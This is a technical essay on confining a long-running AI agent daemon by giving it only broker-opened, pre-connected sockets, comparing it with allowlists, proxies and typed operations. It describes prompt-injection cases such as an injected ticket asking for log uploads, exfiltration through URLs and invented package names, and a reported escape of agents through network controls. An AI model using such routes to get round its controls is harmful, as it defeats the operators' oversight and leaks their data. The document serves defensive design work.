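# Isolating an AI agent daemon by giving it only sockets that are already connected

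## Sockets, capabilities and the powers an agent process normally has

An AI agent daemon is a program that runs in the background for days or months and uses a language model's output to choose its next action. One way to confine it is to give it network connections that a trusted program has already made, and to remove its power to make any others. The trusted program, called the broker, contains no model. It decides which program the daemon may talk to (the peer), opens or accepts the connection, checks who is at the other end, and passes the connection to the daemon. The daemon, called the agent sidecar, runs as a separate process beside a main service. It can send and receive on the connections it is given, but it cannot open others or listen for incoming ones.

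Most parts of this design are old. Unix systems in the 1980s already started network programs with the connection open, and the theory of access behind it is older. But there seems to be no published evaluation of the whole design with a model-driven process inside it, so the case for it depends on the documented behaviour of the parts and on reasoning about how they work together.

### Why the code does not settle what the daemon does

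In an ordinary daemon, the source code and a configuration file determine the destination of each connection. A mail server connects to the hosts that its routing rules produce, and an auditor can read those rules. A model-driven daemon runs a loop in which it sends the model its standing instructions, the event to handle, and the results of earlier actions. It then parses the reply for an action, such as querying a database or fetching a page, and carries it out. If an action takes a host name or a shell command, the model's output determines where the daemon connects. An auditor can learn from the code which kinds of action are possible, but not which ones will happen.

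The best-known way for this to go wrong is prompt injection, in which someone puts text worded as an instruction where the daemon will read it, such as in a support ticket or a log line, and the model acts on it. Instructions and material both reach the model as text, and no method of marking which is which has proved fully reliable. The model can also make mistakes without an attacker, such as inventing a host name or confusing the test database with the live one. Finally, an attacker can compromise the process itself by using a flaw in a parser or a poisoned library to run code inside the daemon. That code can bypass the model and its menu of actions and make any system call (a request to the operating system's kernel) that the process could make.

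A list of permitted hosts inside the daemon's fetch tool will stop many injected instructions and mistaken addresses, but an attacker running code in the same process can ignore it. The kernel can refuse the connection whether the request came from an injected ticket, a model's mistake or an intruder, as long as the kernel is sound and the rule covers every route. Langley (2005), in *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, similarly argued that secure programs are so hard and costly to write that designers should expect exploitable ones and limit how much damage each can do.

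### The life of a TCP socket

TCP is the internet's protocol for reliable two-way streams of bytes, and a socket is a program's end of such a stream. In a tutorial for programmers, Leffler describes a socket as an endpoint of communication that can be given a name. A program sets up a socket through a series of system calls, each of which gives the program a different power.

The `socket` call creates an endpoint and returns a descriptor, the number the process uses to refer to it. According to *socket(2)*, the Linux manual page for the call, a stream socket must be connected before any data can pass. But the call can also create datagram sockets, the kind UDP uses, which need no connection and let a program name a new recipient with every message. A design that controlled only connections would therefore still let the process send datagrams to recipients of its choice.

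To receive connections, a program next calls `bind`, which attaches a local address to the socket. For TCP, this is a machine address and a port number. Binding lets the program claim an address where clients will look for a service. `listen` then allows connections to that address and sets how many may queue. `accept` takes one connection from the queue and returns a second descriptor, for a new socket that is already connected, while the original socket stays open for more connections. The sample server in Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)* makes the calls in this order, with a queue of 20, though it uses local sockets instead of TCP ones. A process that can make all these calls can accept connections from unknown clients, which is what an intruder wants from a backdoor.

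A program opens a connection by calling `connect` with a remote address. The address determines which host, port or service the connection reaches, so the program that supplies it has the power of target selection. According to *connect(2)*, a local firewall or a system-wide security policy can refuse the call. If neither does, the program can choose any address the machine can route to, including that of an internal database that trusts every machine on its network.

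The remaining calls, `send` and `recv` or the more general `write` and `read`, move bytes. On a connected stream socket they need no destination, because the connection already has one. A process that could make only these calls could talk only to its current peer. The broker design depends on the socket interface having separate calls for choosing a peer and talking to it.

### Descriptors, capabilities and ambient authority

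A descriptor is an index into a private table that the kernel keeps for each process. Sechrest's *An Introductory 4.4BSD Interprocess Communication Tutorial* describes this table as the process's view of the rest of the system, with entries for files, devices and sockets. When a process forks, or splits into a parent and a child, the child receives a copy of the table. Sechrest also observes that the program that creates a descriptor is often not the one that uses it. The shell relies on this to run `prog1 | prog2`. It creates a pipe, puts one end in each program's table and starts both programs, neither of which needs any code specific to the other. Running processes can also pass descriptors to one another over a local socket, which is how the broker delivers its connections.

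A capability, in roughly Langley's wording, is an opaque channel that names an object and authorises its holder to use it. He traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. By "opaque" he means that nobody can forge a capability, print it out, or copy it except through an explicit copying operation. He contrasts capabilities with file names, which identify an object without giving any right to it, and passwords, which give a right without identifying anything. Linux's root-privilege flags are also called capabilities, but they don't meet this definition either. The flag CAP_KILL, for example, lets a process send signals that normally only the superuser may send, but the process still has to specify the target separately.

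The Amoeba operating system used a 128-bit number both to name an object and to authorise its use. Because it was only a number, it could be sent over any channel that carries information. Secret web links have the same weakness today. This matters more than usual when a language model has the link, because the model outputs text and an injected instruction may well get it to print the link. The same instruction could get it to print "descriptor 7", but that number is useless outside the process whose descriptor table it indexes.

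Langley argued that Unix file descriptors meet his definition. If a process opens a file and the owner then changes the permissions, the process can keep reading, because the descriptor carries the authority. Telling another process the descriptor's number gives it no access, and only the kernel can transfer the reference itself. A connected TCP socket fits this description well, because it identifies one connection with one peer, and a process that holds it needs no further permission to use it.

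However, a passed TCP socket behaves like a capability only in a process that can no longer call `connect`. According to *connect(2)*, a program can dissolve a TCP socket's association by calling `connect` with the address family AF_UNSPEC, and can then connect the same socket to another address. A sidecar that received a socket connected to a ticket database could therefore reconnect it to a different server. Unix domain stream sockets can connect successfully only once.

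Such a process would also have to lose its ambient authority, the power it has just by running as a particular user on a particular machine. Langley gives the example of vim, the text editor he used to write his report. Vim had no reason to read his secret keys and mail them to someone, but it could have, because his user account could. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) set out to bring practical capabilities to Unix, and the web browser was one of their main cases. A browser parses pages from many untrusted sources and, they point out, acts with the full power of the user.

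For the network, this authority comes from names. Watson and colleagues count socket addresses among the global namespaces of a Unix system, which are sets of names that every process shares. These addresses include internet addresses and ports, as well as the file paths that identify local sockets. An agent daemon started in the usual way, under an ordinary account and with no sandbox, can therefore connect to any machine it can route to and any service on its own machine that accepts local connections, even if its only task is to summarise tickets. It can also listen on a port for incoming connections and try every local socket whose file permissions allow it.

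capOS's *Proposal*, an undated design document for a research operating system, turns this around. Its processes start with no authority and receive named capabilities at launch. A TcpSocket capability covers one connection, and a separate NetworkManager capability carries the right to create sockets. The broker and the sidecar divide their powers along almost the same line. The difference is that an ordinary Linux process starts out with something like the NetworkManager capability, so on Linux somebody has to take it away.

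### Programs that start with the connection open

The practice of having one program make a connection and another use it goes back at least to inetd, which appeared in the 4.3BSD version of Unix. Debian's *INETD(8)* describes how inetd listens on behalf of many services and starts the right program when a request arrives, which saves resources by running one daemon in place of several. In "nowait" mode, inetd accepts the connection itself and gives the program only the new connected socket, as its standard input, output and error. In "wait" mode, the program gets the original service socket, so a stream service must accept connections itself. Only "nowait" resembles the broker design. Datagram services must use "wait" because they have no accepted connection for inetd to hand over.

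*UNIX Client-Server Program Interface, UCSPI-1996* (Bernstein, 1996) extended this practice to outgoing connections. UCSPI is a convention for small command-line tools. A client tool connects to the address on its command line, then starts an application with descriptor 6 reading from the connection and descriptor 7 writing to it, and makes no further connections. A server tool accepts a connection, starts the application with descriptor 0 for reading and descriptor 1 for writing, and continues to accept others. Environment variables carry the local and remote addresses, so the application can identify its peer without having chosen it. Bernstein wanted programs to keep working in the move from IPv4 to IPv6 without being recompiled, and shell scripts to be able to use the network.

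Neither tool restricts a process's network access. inetd can run a service under a less privileged account than root, but an ordinary account can still open connections. Bernstein's tools set up descriptors and environment variables, and may also fork and change some signal settings, but otherwise leave the process as it was. The application can still call `connect`, even though it does not need to. Both schemes also start a new program for each connection or service, which does not suit an agent that runs for weeks and needs replacement connections during that time.

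Langley found in his 2005 report that descriptors alone were not enough, because a process holding them could still use all the ambient authority that Unix gives it. He therefore patched the Linux kernel to deny marked processes every system call outside a fixed list. The list includes `accept`, `read` and `write`, but not `connect` or `bind`. It also includes `socketcall`, the single entry point for socket operations, including `connect`, on 32-bit Linux on Intel processors. A filter that checked only the call's name would have let `connect` through there, so the patch would also have had to check the arguments.

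He then split a web server into separate processes under these rules. One process held the listening socket and passed each accepted connection to a second, which handled encryption and passed it to a third, which parsed the request. Langley reasoned that an attacker who completely took over the encryption process could steal its key, read traffic before encryption, fake connections and mount denial-of-service attacks. They could not start a backdoor shell, attack the internal network from that host or wander through the file system. He based this on the design, not on an attempted attack. He also acknowledged that the intruder would get everything the process handled in its normal work. The same would be true of an intruder in an agent sidecar.

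Capsicum added a comparable restriction to the FreeBSD kernel, along with finer control over what a process may do with each descriptor. A process that enters capability mode loses access to the global namespaces, and neither it nor its descendants can leave the mode.

### An illustrative incident-triage daemon

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A company runs a daemon that triages incidents. When monitoring raises an alarm, the daemon reads the new ticket, queries a language model for the likely cause and writes a first assessment. A human operator can question the daemon or tell it to drop a case.

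The daemon needs three connections. Two go out, one to a model gateway, the internal service that forwards requests to the language model, and one to the ticket database. The broker opens both, to addresses in a configuration file that the sidecar cannot change. The third comes in from the operator. The broker listens for it, accepts it, authenticates the operator, and only then passes the socket on. Descriptors and messages about starting and stopping travel over the control channel, a local socket between the two processes.

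| Socket power | Broker | Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Create a network socket (`socket`) | Yes | No |
| Claim a local address (`bind`) | Yes, for the operator's port | No |
| Wait for callers and admit one (`listen`, `accept`) | Yes, and authenticates the operator before handover | No |
| Choose a destination (`connect`, or the address on a datagram) | Yes, for the gateway and the database | No |
| Point an existing TCP socket elsewhere (`connect` with AF_UNSPEC) | Not needed | No |
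| Exchange data with a peer (`send`, `recv`, `read`, `write`) | Only as far as checking the peer requires | Yes, on the three connections |
| Transfer descriptors over the control channel | Sends them | Receives them |

The builder has to enforce every "No" in the sidecar's column, because an ordinary Linux process can do most of these things as soon as it starts.

Suppose a customer writes a ticket asking the daemon to upload last night's logs to a server the customer names, to speed up diagnosis. If the model follows this instruction, a daemon with ordinary powers and a general upload tool needs only `socket`, `connect` and `send` to carry it out. The sidecar has no socket connected to that server and no call that would create one. It could still paste the logs into the ticket, where the customer may be able to read them, because it has an open database connection and controls what it writes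 there.

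## Deciding whether passed sockets suit the job

The choice depends mostly on whether somebody can list the agent's peers before it starts. Passed sockets work well if so, and badly if finding the right peer is part of the agent's job. To find out which case applies, a builder can list the peers and ask two questions about each.

### Listing the peers

The list should include every program that exchanges data with the daemon, along with its address and port, which side starts the connection, and why. For the incident-triage daemon, the list contains the model gateway, the ticket database and the operator. A first list is usually too short, because libraries make their own connections. An error reporter may send crash reports to its maker, and a program that connects by name usually has to ask a DNS server for the address. Running the daemon on a test machine and recording its connections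 for a few days should reveal most of these. Under the broker design, the broker does the DNS lookups. The builder can turn off the crash reports or have the broker open another connection for them.

The first question is whether the peer is known before the task starts. A peer counts as known if a person could put its address in a configuration file, or if the sidecar picks it from a fixed set. For example, if the company keeps a separate ticket database for each of twelve regions, the sidecar can ask for the Oslo tickets and the broker can look up the address. But an injected instruction could then get the sidecar to ask for any of the twelve regions' tickets.

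The other question is who should choose the destination. For a database of customer records, the people who run the service should choose, and nothing in a ticket should be able to change their choice. A web research agent has to decide which page to read next, so the model must supply the destination and the builder can only decide who checks it.

Passed sockets fit when the peers are known and the company should choose them. An agent that needs only a few fixed actions from a known peer may not need a socket at all. If the model has to choose the peers, a trusted program or the kernel must check each choice. One daemon may need more than one of these arrangements, since the right one can differ from peer to peer.

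### Who names the destination and who checks it

The loosest boundary is a general permission to use the network. A program declares that it needs network access, and once the user agrees, it can connect anywhere. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system, which is of this kind, to MCP servers. These are programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many of them run on the user's machine with all the rights of the agent that started them.

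In AgentBound, each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the capabilities it needs, meaning Android-style permissions rather than unforgeable references. The entry for outgoing connections covers network access in general, without naming a host. An automatic generator included this entry in 83.1% of the manifests it wrote for 296 popular servers. The entry alone would therefore only separate the minority of servers that need no network from the large majority that could connect anywhere.

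AgentBound therefore adds a step at launch, when the user approves the exact URLs a server may contact. The server runs in a container, which looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts, adds a firewall rule for each and blocks all other traffic. This is an allowlist, because the server still chooses which address to connect to and the firewall checks it. Since the rules apply to IP addresses, the server can probably also reach any other website that shares an approved address, as websites at large hosting companies often do. The addresses are looked up only at launch, so the list will go out of date when a service moves. This matters more for a daemon that runs for months than for an agent session that lasts an afternoon.

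Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBound with a server they had written to steal an SSH key, the secret file that lets a user log in to other machines. Without confinement, the server sent the key out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access restricted as well, it could not read the key. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that AgentBound could stop eight of these but not five others, and that the last combined several attacks, only some of which it could prevent. One of the eight was a Google Maps server whose code assembled a hidden address and connected there instead of to Google. The five included a clock server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool, and a server open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database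 commands into ordinary input. Neither attack needed an unapproved destination, so passed sockets would not have stopped them either.

These tests evaluated enforcement. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand, and a tester approved the permissions, so the results don't show whether ordinary users would approve the right URLs. AgentBound confines the tool servers in a container but leaves the agent that calls them outside it, so the triage daemon's own loop would need separate confinement.

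The reported accuracy of the generated manifests, 80.9%, is based on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. Their percentages work out to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions still open, so the accuracy figure is 17 out of 21. A comparison with manifests written by hand for 48 servers is stronger evidence. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries, and in 23 of the 29 disagreements the generator had left out a capability. Such an omission makes a server fail, which is safer than giving it access it does not need.

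The overhead was small. Going by the published averages, the container added 89 to 321 milliseconds to a server's start on a Mac and 181 to 433 on Debian Linux. Once a server was running, file operations, web requests and similar actions took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 longer on Debian.

An allowlist can be as short as one destination. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox that runs a coding agent on a Mac in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Its kill switch blocks all outgoing traffic except to api.anthropic.com, where the agent reaches its model, and users cannot add a second destination. The agent can turn the switch on from inside the sandbox, but only the user can approve turning it off. The agent can also listen for connections. When a program in the sandbox opens a port, SideKernel makes that port available on the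 Mac itself. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service there.

Prasakis, who wrote SideKernel, compared it with four other sandboxes using 23 yes-or-no checks for useful features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. Docker Sandboxes passed all five networking checks. SideKernel passed three of them, because it had no allowlist that users could edit and no record of the sites contacted. The checks do not measure speed or resistance to attack, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

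An egress proxy enforces a longer list of hosts. All outgoing traffic must pass through the proxy, which checks each requested host against the list. Docker Sandboxes works in much the same way, and its users can see which domains the agent has contacted and change the list while the agent runs. Prasakis plans to replace SideKernel's kill switch with such a proxy.

Rivet's *Networking* describes a design closer to the broker. In Rivet's agentOS, the agent's code runs in an isolated environment and never opens a real socket on the host. When the agent asks to connect to an outside name, a trusted component that Rivet calls a sidecar checks whether the agent may make outgoing connections, looks up the address, refuses restricted ranges, and opens the connection itself. The sidecar connects to the same address it checked, so that an attacker who controls a domain can't return a harmless address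 for the check and an internal one for the connection. Servers that the agent starts can answer only inside the environment, unless the trusted configuration exempts a port.

In both agentOS and the broker design, trusted code opens the real connection. In agentOS, the agent supplies the destination, so trusted code has to interpret a name that may come from an attacker. The broker reads its destinations from configuration, so the sidecar can't use a lookalike name or a DNS trick to reach a different one. This also leaves less trusted code for a hostile process to attack. That is an advantage because, as Prasakis notes, the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 got out by exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities in their network controls. How large the advantage would be in practice is hard to say, since Rivet describes how its controls work but reports no tests of them.

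### Giving the agent an operation and no socket

For some peers, even a connected socket is more than the agent needs. Grida's *Execution authority*, a set of design rules from a software project, classifies an operation by who chooses the inputs that carry authority, such as a URL or a command, and by how tightly the program limits the effects. In Grida's example, a function called `fetch` is an ordinary service if it always contacts one address set by the developers. If the model can supply any URL, the function is as risky as letting the model run commands. A third version accepts a URL from the model but checks every connection against destinations the user has already granted.

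Grida recommends giving the model "structured capabilities" where possible. These are operations with limited inputs and effects. The model can choose their input values but never receives the underlying socket. For the triage daemon, a trusted program could keep the database connection and offer two operations, `read_ticket(number)` and `add_assessment(number, text)`. An intruder in the sidecar could then call those two operations but not send their own database commands.

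The drawback of typed operations is that somebody has to write and maintain each one. The trusted program also grows and has to parse requests from a process that may be hostile. Existing client libraries are little help to the sidecar, because they expect a connection. A typed operation therefore suits a peer that can do far more than the agent needs, such as a database. A socket is better for a peer with a narrow interface and long streamed replies, such as the model gateway. The triage daemon could sensibly use one of each.

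The process still needs to be confined when it uses typed operations, because an intruder's code can bypass them just as it can bypass a host list in a fetch tool. Grida treats an agent as raw execution if it runs its own loop and can start tools or other programs, and requires confinement for the agent and everything it starts. Grida lists scenarios that an implementation must pass to support its rules, but reports no results.

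### Reach that is off by default

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, argue that agents, unlike ordinary processes, should start unable to reach anything. They reason that an injected instruction that takes over the model also takes over any defences inside the agent, such as prompt instructions about which data to protect. Enforcement therefore has to be outside the agent, at a point that all its traffic crosses. From there, a policy authority would grant the agent a narrow, revocable capability for each task, specifying the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

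Network engineers have a standard objection to putting such functions in the network, the end-to-end argument that a function belongs at the endpoints of a connection when only they can carry it out completely. Tran and colleagues reply that the endpoint here is the agent, which cannot reliably stop its own leaks.

Network capabilities come from research on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with unwanted traffic. The internet lets any host send packets to any address, and the receiver cannot stop them before they arrive. In *SIFF* (2004), Yaar, Perrig and Song proposed a way for receivers to do this. During a handshake between sender and receiver, each router on the path adds a mark to the packet, and the marks together form a capability. If the receiver returns the capability, the sender can include it in later packets, which get priority over ordinary traffic. Each router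 checks its own mark and drops the packet if that mark is wrong. The marks change over time, so a receiver can end a flow by not sending the new ones. In *A DoS-limiting Network Architecture*, Yang, Wetherall and Anderson developed a related scheme called TVA, in which senders also need short-term authorisation from the receiver, and tested it in simulation.

Both schemes protect a receiver from unwanted senders, but an agent that may leak data needs to be restricted as a sender. If an attacker injects an instruction for the agent to send files to the attacker's server, that server will grant permission. Something on the agent's side therefore has to issue the capability, as Tran and colleagues propose and as the broker does when it passes a socket.

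In *CapNet*, Burtsev, Johnson and colleagues (2017) came closer to this by designing a cloud network in which no machine can send anything until it holds a capability for a flow, a one-way path to a particular machine. A flow can be limited to one protocol or port. A machine can pass on a copy of a capability with narrower rights, and whoever granted a capability can revoke it along with every copy made from it. A central controller enforces the rules in the network's switches, so the machines can run unmodified software.

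CapNet identifies a sender by the switch port its machine is attached to, so rights belong to a whole physical or virtual machine. If an agent sidecar and its main service share a machine, CapNet cannot give the service a database connection without letting the agent use the same path. A descriptor belongs to one process, so the broker can give the connection to the service without giving it to the agent.

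Tran and colleagues propose a reference design that puts a checking program, or sidecar, beside each agent, but they report no measurements. They acknowledge that blocking unapproved destinations does not stop an agent from sending too much information to an approved one, and they want a second, context-aware check for that. They also accept that fixed rules work well only when the agents and their workflows are known in advance. In practice, agents often start other agents, use new tools and contact new peers while they run.

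### Work that needs unknown destinations

The main reason not to use passed sockets is that some programs only discover which hosts they need while running. A research agent follows a search result to a site that nobody listed in advance, the site redirects it elsewhere, and the page loads scripts and images from several more hosts. A package installer reads a list of dependencies and downloads whatever they require. A browser makes dozens of connections and normally opens them itself. If the broker opened every connection these programs requested, it would be slower than letting them call `connect` and no more restrictive.

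A boundary that blocks ordinary work also burdens the people who use it. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 8 of the 33 people who had used a sandbox for coding agents said that getting the network to work was difficult, and 9 of the 35 who had never used one said that the security benefit did not seem worth the effort. The sample was small and came largely from Prasakis's own contacts, but it makes sense that people will turn off a control that keeps blocking their work. Passed sockets are the wrong main boundary for a general research or coding agent.

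Several hybrid designs let such an agent work, but each gives it back some power. In the simplest, the broker passes a socket connected to an egress proxy. The sidecar still cannot call `connect`, but it names a host in its request to the proxy, so it can again choose its targets from those on the proxy's list. An encrypted connection through a web proxy normally takes up a whole socket, so the broker has to supply a new one for each site. The list also needs care, because an entry for a public file-sharing site would let the agent upload data to anybody's account there.

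The sidecar could instead ask the broker for a host by name, and the broker could check the request, connect and pass the socket back. The broker could then become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. It may be able to reach internal systems that the sidecar cannot, and an injected instruction could get the sidecar a connection to one just by naming it. The broker should therefore refuse internal addresses unless someone has explicitly granted access to them, and should connect to exactly the address it checked. Grida rejects a broker that accepts any URL and headers from the model, because such a broker recreates unlimited access outside the boundary.

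Grida allows a `web_fetch` operation with tighter limits. The trusted program converts the model's URL to a standard form and checks its scheme, host and port against an existing grant. It checks every redirect the same way, and removes credentials when a redirect leads to another site. The agent can again choose which page to fetch on any granted site, and it can also send data out, because the URL can carry text. Bühler and colleagues describe a poisoned tool description containing an instruction for the model to put a file's contents into the URL of a web request. Their firewall would block that request because nobody had approved the attacker's site, but the same trick would work on an approved site whose logs the attacker could read.

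The builder can install packages before the agent starts work. AgentBound's container, for example, installs the server's package from a public registry before it applies the firewall rules. This works if the builder knows at launch what the agent will need. However, a package may run its own scripts while the network is still open, and Grida requires separate confinement for such scripts. The builder can also use an internal mirror, a company server that holds copies of packages. The mirror is a fixed peer, so the broker can pass a socket for it, and the agent can choose packages but not hosts. If the mirror fetches missing packages from a public registry, though, the agent could send out a short message by requesting an invented package name.

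The last option is to put the research in a separate process that can browse freely but has no tickets, credentials or database connection. The triage daemon sends it a question and receives text. An attacker who took over the research process could connect to any site on the web, but would find little to steal except the questions. The daemon would still have to treat the answers as untrusted, like the tickets. Of these hybrids, this one restores the least network access to the process that holds the company's data.

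### Counting the triage daemon's destinations

Suppose the triage daemon's machine can reach 200 internal servers and the public internet. The daemon needs outgoing connections to two of those servers, the gateway and the database.

| Boundary | Who names the destination | Who checks it | What the daemon can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| General network permission | Daemon | Nobody, once the user agrees | 200 internal servers and the public internet |
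| AgentBound's firewall, with two approved URLs | Daemon | Firewall, by IP address | Two machines, and possibly other services on them |
| SideKernel with the kill switch on | Daemon | Sandbox, against one fixed entry | One public model service, and neither peer it needs |
| Egress proxy with two entries | Daemon | Proxy, at each request | Two services |
| Rivet agentOS, if its policy allows only the two | Daemon | Trusted component, before it connects | Two services |
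| Passed sockets | Broker's configuration | Broker, before handover | Two services, over connections already made |
| Typed operations | Trusted program's configuration | Trusted program, at each call | No service directly, only the operations on offer |

Switching from a two-entry allowlist enforced outside the process to passed sockets leaves the same two destinations reachable but limits what an intruder can do with them. Under an allowlist, the intruder can open hundreds of connections to the database, or reconnect after an administrator closes one. With passed sockets, they have only the connections that the broker gave them. However, the broker has to replace connections that fail, and the daemon needs client libraries that accept an existing socket. These requirements are reasonable for a daemon that uses the same two peers for months, but an allowlist is probably better for a coding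 session of an hour or two.

If the company wants the daemon to consult the documentation of 30 suppliers, an allowlist grows to 32 entries. The broker could instead pass a third outgoing socket, connected to a fetch service that allows only those 30 sites. The sidecar would then hold three outgoing sockets but could cause requests to 32 places, so an auditor has to count the destinations behind each socket. If the fetch service accepted any public URL, the customer who asked for last night's logs could still get them through requests to the customer's own server, with a few lines of the logs in each URL.

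## Opening, checking and handing over a connection

Once the sidecar holds a connection, it can send anything to the peer, so the broker must finish its checks before handing the connection over. The triage daemon needs two procedures, one for the connections the broker opens to the model gateway and the ticket database, and one for the operator's incoming connection.

### Opening an outbound connection

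To connect the sidecar to the ticket database, the broker takes six steps.

1. It reads the target from the operator's configuration. The sidecar may ask for the connection by a label such as `tickets`, but the host, the port and the acceptable addresses come from the file. If an entry is missing, the broker stops with an error, because a guessed default could turn out to be somebody else's service.
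2. It resolves the host name. A name can have several addresses, and the answer can change between one lookup and the next.
3. It checks the address. If the company keeps its databases in the range 10.20.0.0/16, the broker refuses everything outside it. That rules out the machine's own loopback address and 169.254.169.254, where many cloud providers offer credentials to programs on the machine.
4. It connects to exactly the address it has just checked, as Rivet's trusted component does, with no second lookup.
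5. It authenticates the peer. The address shows where the broker sent its packets, but the wrong program may be answering there. With TLS, the usual protocol for encrypting a TCP connection, the server presents a certificate for its name and proves that it holds the matching private key.
6. It passes the descriptor to the sidecar and closes its own copy.

If any step fails, the broker closes the socket and sends the sidecar an error. The broker should not fall back to an unauthenticated connection, because an attacker who can disrupt the authentication could then force the broker to use one.

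The kernel can help authenticate a peer on the same machine. According to Arch Linux, the socket option SO_PEERCRED returns the process ID, user and group of the peer on a local stream connection. The kernel records these values at the `connect`, `listen` or `socketpair` call, so they may be out of date if the peer has since changed user or given its socket to another process.

### Admitting the operator

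For the operator's connection, the broker binds one address, listens there and accepts a caller. It checks the caller's address, authenticates the person (for example, by a client certificate) and looks up whether that person may give orders to this daemon. It passes on the socket that `accept` returned only after these checks succeed. It never passes the listening socket, because that would let the sidecar admit callers by itself. A time limit on logins stops idle callers from using up the broker's descriptors.

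The address that the broker binds matters as much as the login. hyperhive is an open-source project that runs Claude agents in containers on NixOS, a Linux distribution. It can copy an agent's saved state to a store on another machine. hyperhive's *Snapshot store* explains that the receiving service binds only the machine's address on a private network built with WireGuard, a protocol that encrypts traffic between known machines. The firewall opens the port only on that network's interface. If the service listened on every address, anyone who could reach the machine could write to the agents' state without authenticating.

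The broker must also avoid reading past the end of the login. Many libraries read from a socket in large blocks, so if the operator's client sends its first question straight after the login, one block may contain both. The broker has then removed the question from the socket, and passing the descriptor won't put it back. hyperhive has the same problem with its transfers, because the snapshot directly follows a one-line header and the receiver has to stop reading at the end of that line. For the triage daemon, the simplest solution is a protocol in which the operator's client waits for a reply to the login before sending anything else.

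### Passing a descriptor with SCM_RIGHTS

A descriptor's number is valid only within its own process, so the broker must have the kernel copy the table entry that the number refers to. It does this with SCM_RIGHTS, a type of control message that can accompany ordinary data over a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine.

Suppose the database connection is descriptor 9 in the broker. The broker calls `sendmsg` with some ordinary data and a control message of type SCM_RIGHTS that contains the number 9. The kernel looks up entry 9 in the broker's descriptor table and stores a reference to the connection in the message. The sidecar calls `recvmsg` with one buffer for data and another for control messages. The kernel then adds the connection to the sidecar's table under a free number, such as 5, and writes that number into the control buffer. None of these steps sends a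 packet to the database. Arch Linux's manual compares the result to `dup`, which gives a process a second descriptor for something it already has open.

The connection stays open until every process has closed its copy of the socket. If the broker keeps a copy so that it can cut the connection off later, the database won't receive the end of the stream when the sidecar closes its own. The broker therefore has to watch for the sidecar to finish and then close its copy too.

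On Linux, a message over a stream socket must contain at least one byte of ordinary data to carry a descriptor. One message can carry up to 253 descriptors. If the receiver's control buffer is too small, or the receiver has reached its limit on open files, the kernel closes the excess descriptors.

Matching a descriptor to the right message can be hard because a stream socket does not preserve the boundaries between messages. In the manual's example, the sender transmits four bytes, then one byte with a descriptor, then another four bytes. A receiver with a 20-byte buffer gets the first five bytes and the descriptor in one call, so the descriptor arrives with data from an earlier message. A program that reads the channel through an ordinary buffered reader gets the bytes but loses the descriptor, because only `recvmsg` can deliver it.

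*feat(#2862): fd-carrying line framing for the priv socket* (atlas, 2026) originally kept incoming descriptors in a queue and gave the oldest to each request as its last byte arrived. A mismatch would have written one agent's state into another transfer's socket, and no type check would have caught the error. atlas, a hyperhive contributor, then realised that hyperhive opens a new local connection for each request, so each connection carries only one request, and deleted the 279 lines of matching code and tests 24 minutes after writing them.

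The triage daemon's control channel stays open for months and carries many messages, so it can't rely on that. It can instead use a SOCK_SEQPACKET socket, a type of local socket that keeps messages separate, and carry at most one descriptor in each message. gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, has a small Go package that works similarly. According to pkg.go.dev's *fdchannel* (2026), it requires a SOCK_SEQPACKET socket and sends or receives one descriptor per call. Its functions have no parameter for a label, so the broker would have to send the word `tickets` separately and match it to the right descriptor. The package is also missing from the latest version of its module, so it would be better to copy the idea than to depend on the code.

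The broker should create the control channel with `socketpair`, which returns two local sockets already connected to each other, and give one to the sidecar at startup. Neither socket has a name, so no other process can connect to the channel. Cloudflare's *Know your SCM_RIGHTS* (2018) gives sample code that instead listens at a path in `/tmp` and grants every local user access. This is convenient for a demonstration, but any user who can reach the path could send the receiver a descriptor.

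### Inheriting a connection at startup

inetd and Bernstein's tools rely on inheritance, in which a program starts with the connection already in its descriptor table. This needs neither SCM_RIGHTS nor a control channel. hyperhive's root helper can receive its listening socket in the same way. If the variable LISTEN_FDS is 1 and LISTEN_PID matches its own process ID, it uses descriptor 3 instead of binding a socket.

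A process can inherit sockets only when it starts. If the ticket database drops its connection, the sidecar has to restart to get a new one, and may lose the case it was working on. With SCM_RIGHTS, the broker can send a replacement to the running process.

A new program can also inherit descriptors it was not meant to have, because it receives every open descriptor that lacks the close-on-exec flag. This flag tells the kernel to close the descriptor when the process starts another program. If a broker did not set the flag on its listening socket, the sidecar would inherit that socket as well.

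The triage sidecar can use both methods, inheriting the control channel and receiving its other connections over it. For a job that lasts a few minutes and needs one connection, inheritance alone is simpler and leaves less code to get wrong.

### Checking what arrived

The two functions below sketch the exchange for the triage daemon. When a `require` line fails, the function closes every descriptor it has opened or received for this connection and reports an error.

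```
# Broker
open_for_sidecar(label):
    target = config[label]                   # no entry: error
    addr   = resolve(target.host)
    require addr in target.allowed_range
    tcp    = connect(addr, target.port)      # close-on-exec, time limit
    conn   = authenticate(tcp, target)       # returns the socket to pass
    require is_stream(conn) and is_connected(conn)
    require not is_listening(conn)
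    sendmsg(control, data=label, rights=[conn])
    close(conn)

# Sidecar
receive_connection():
    label, fds, flags = recvmsg(control, room_for=4, MSG_CMSG_CLOEXEC)
    require MSG_CTRUNC not in flags
    require count(fds) == 1 and label in expected
    require is_stream(fds[0]) and is_connected(fds[0])
    require not is_listening(fds[0])
    require peer(fds[0]) == expected[label]
    return label, fds[0]
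```

The sidecar leaves room for four descriptors although it expects one, so that it can see an extra one and reject the message.

| Check | How to make it on Linux | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| One descriptor, as expected | Count them, and reject the message if `recvmsg` sets MSG_CTRUNC | A missing or extra descriptor |
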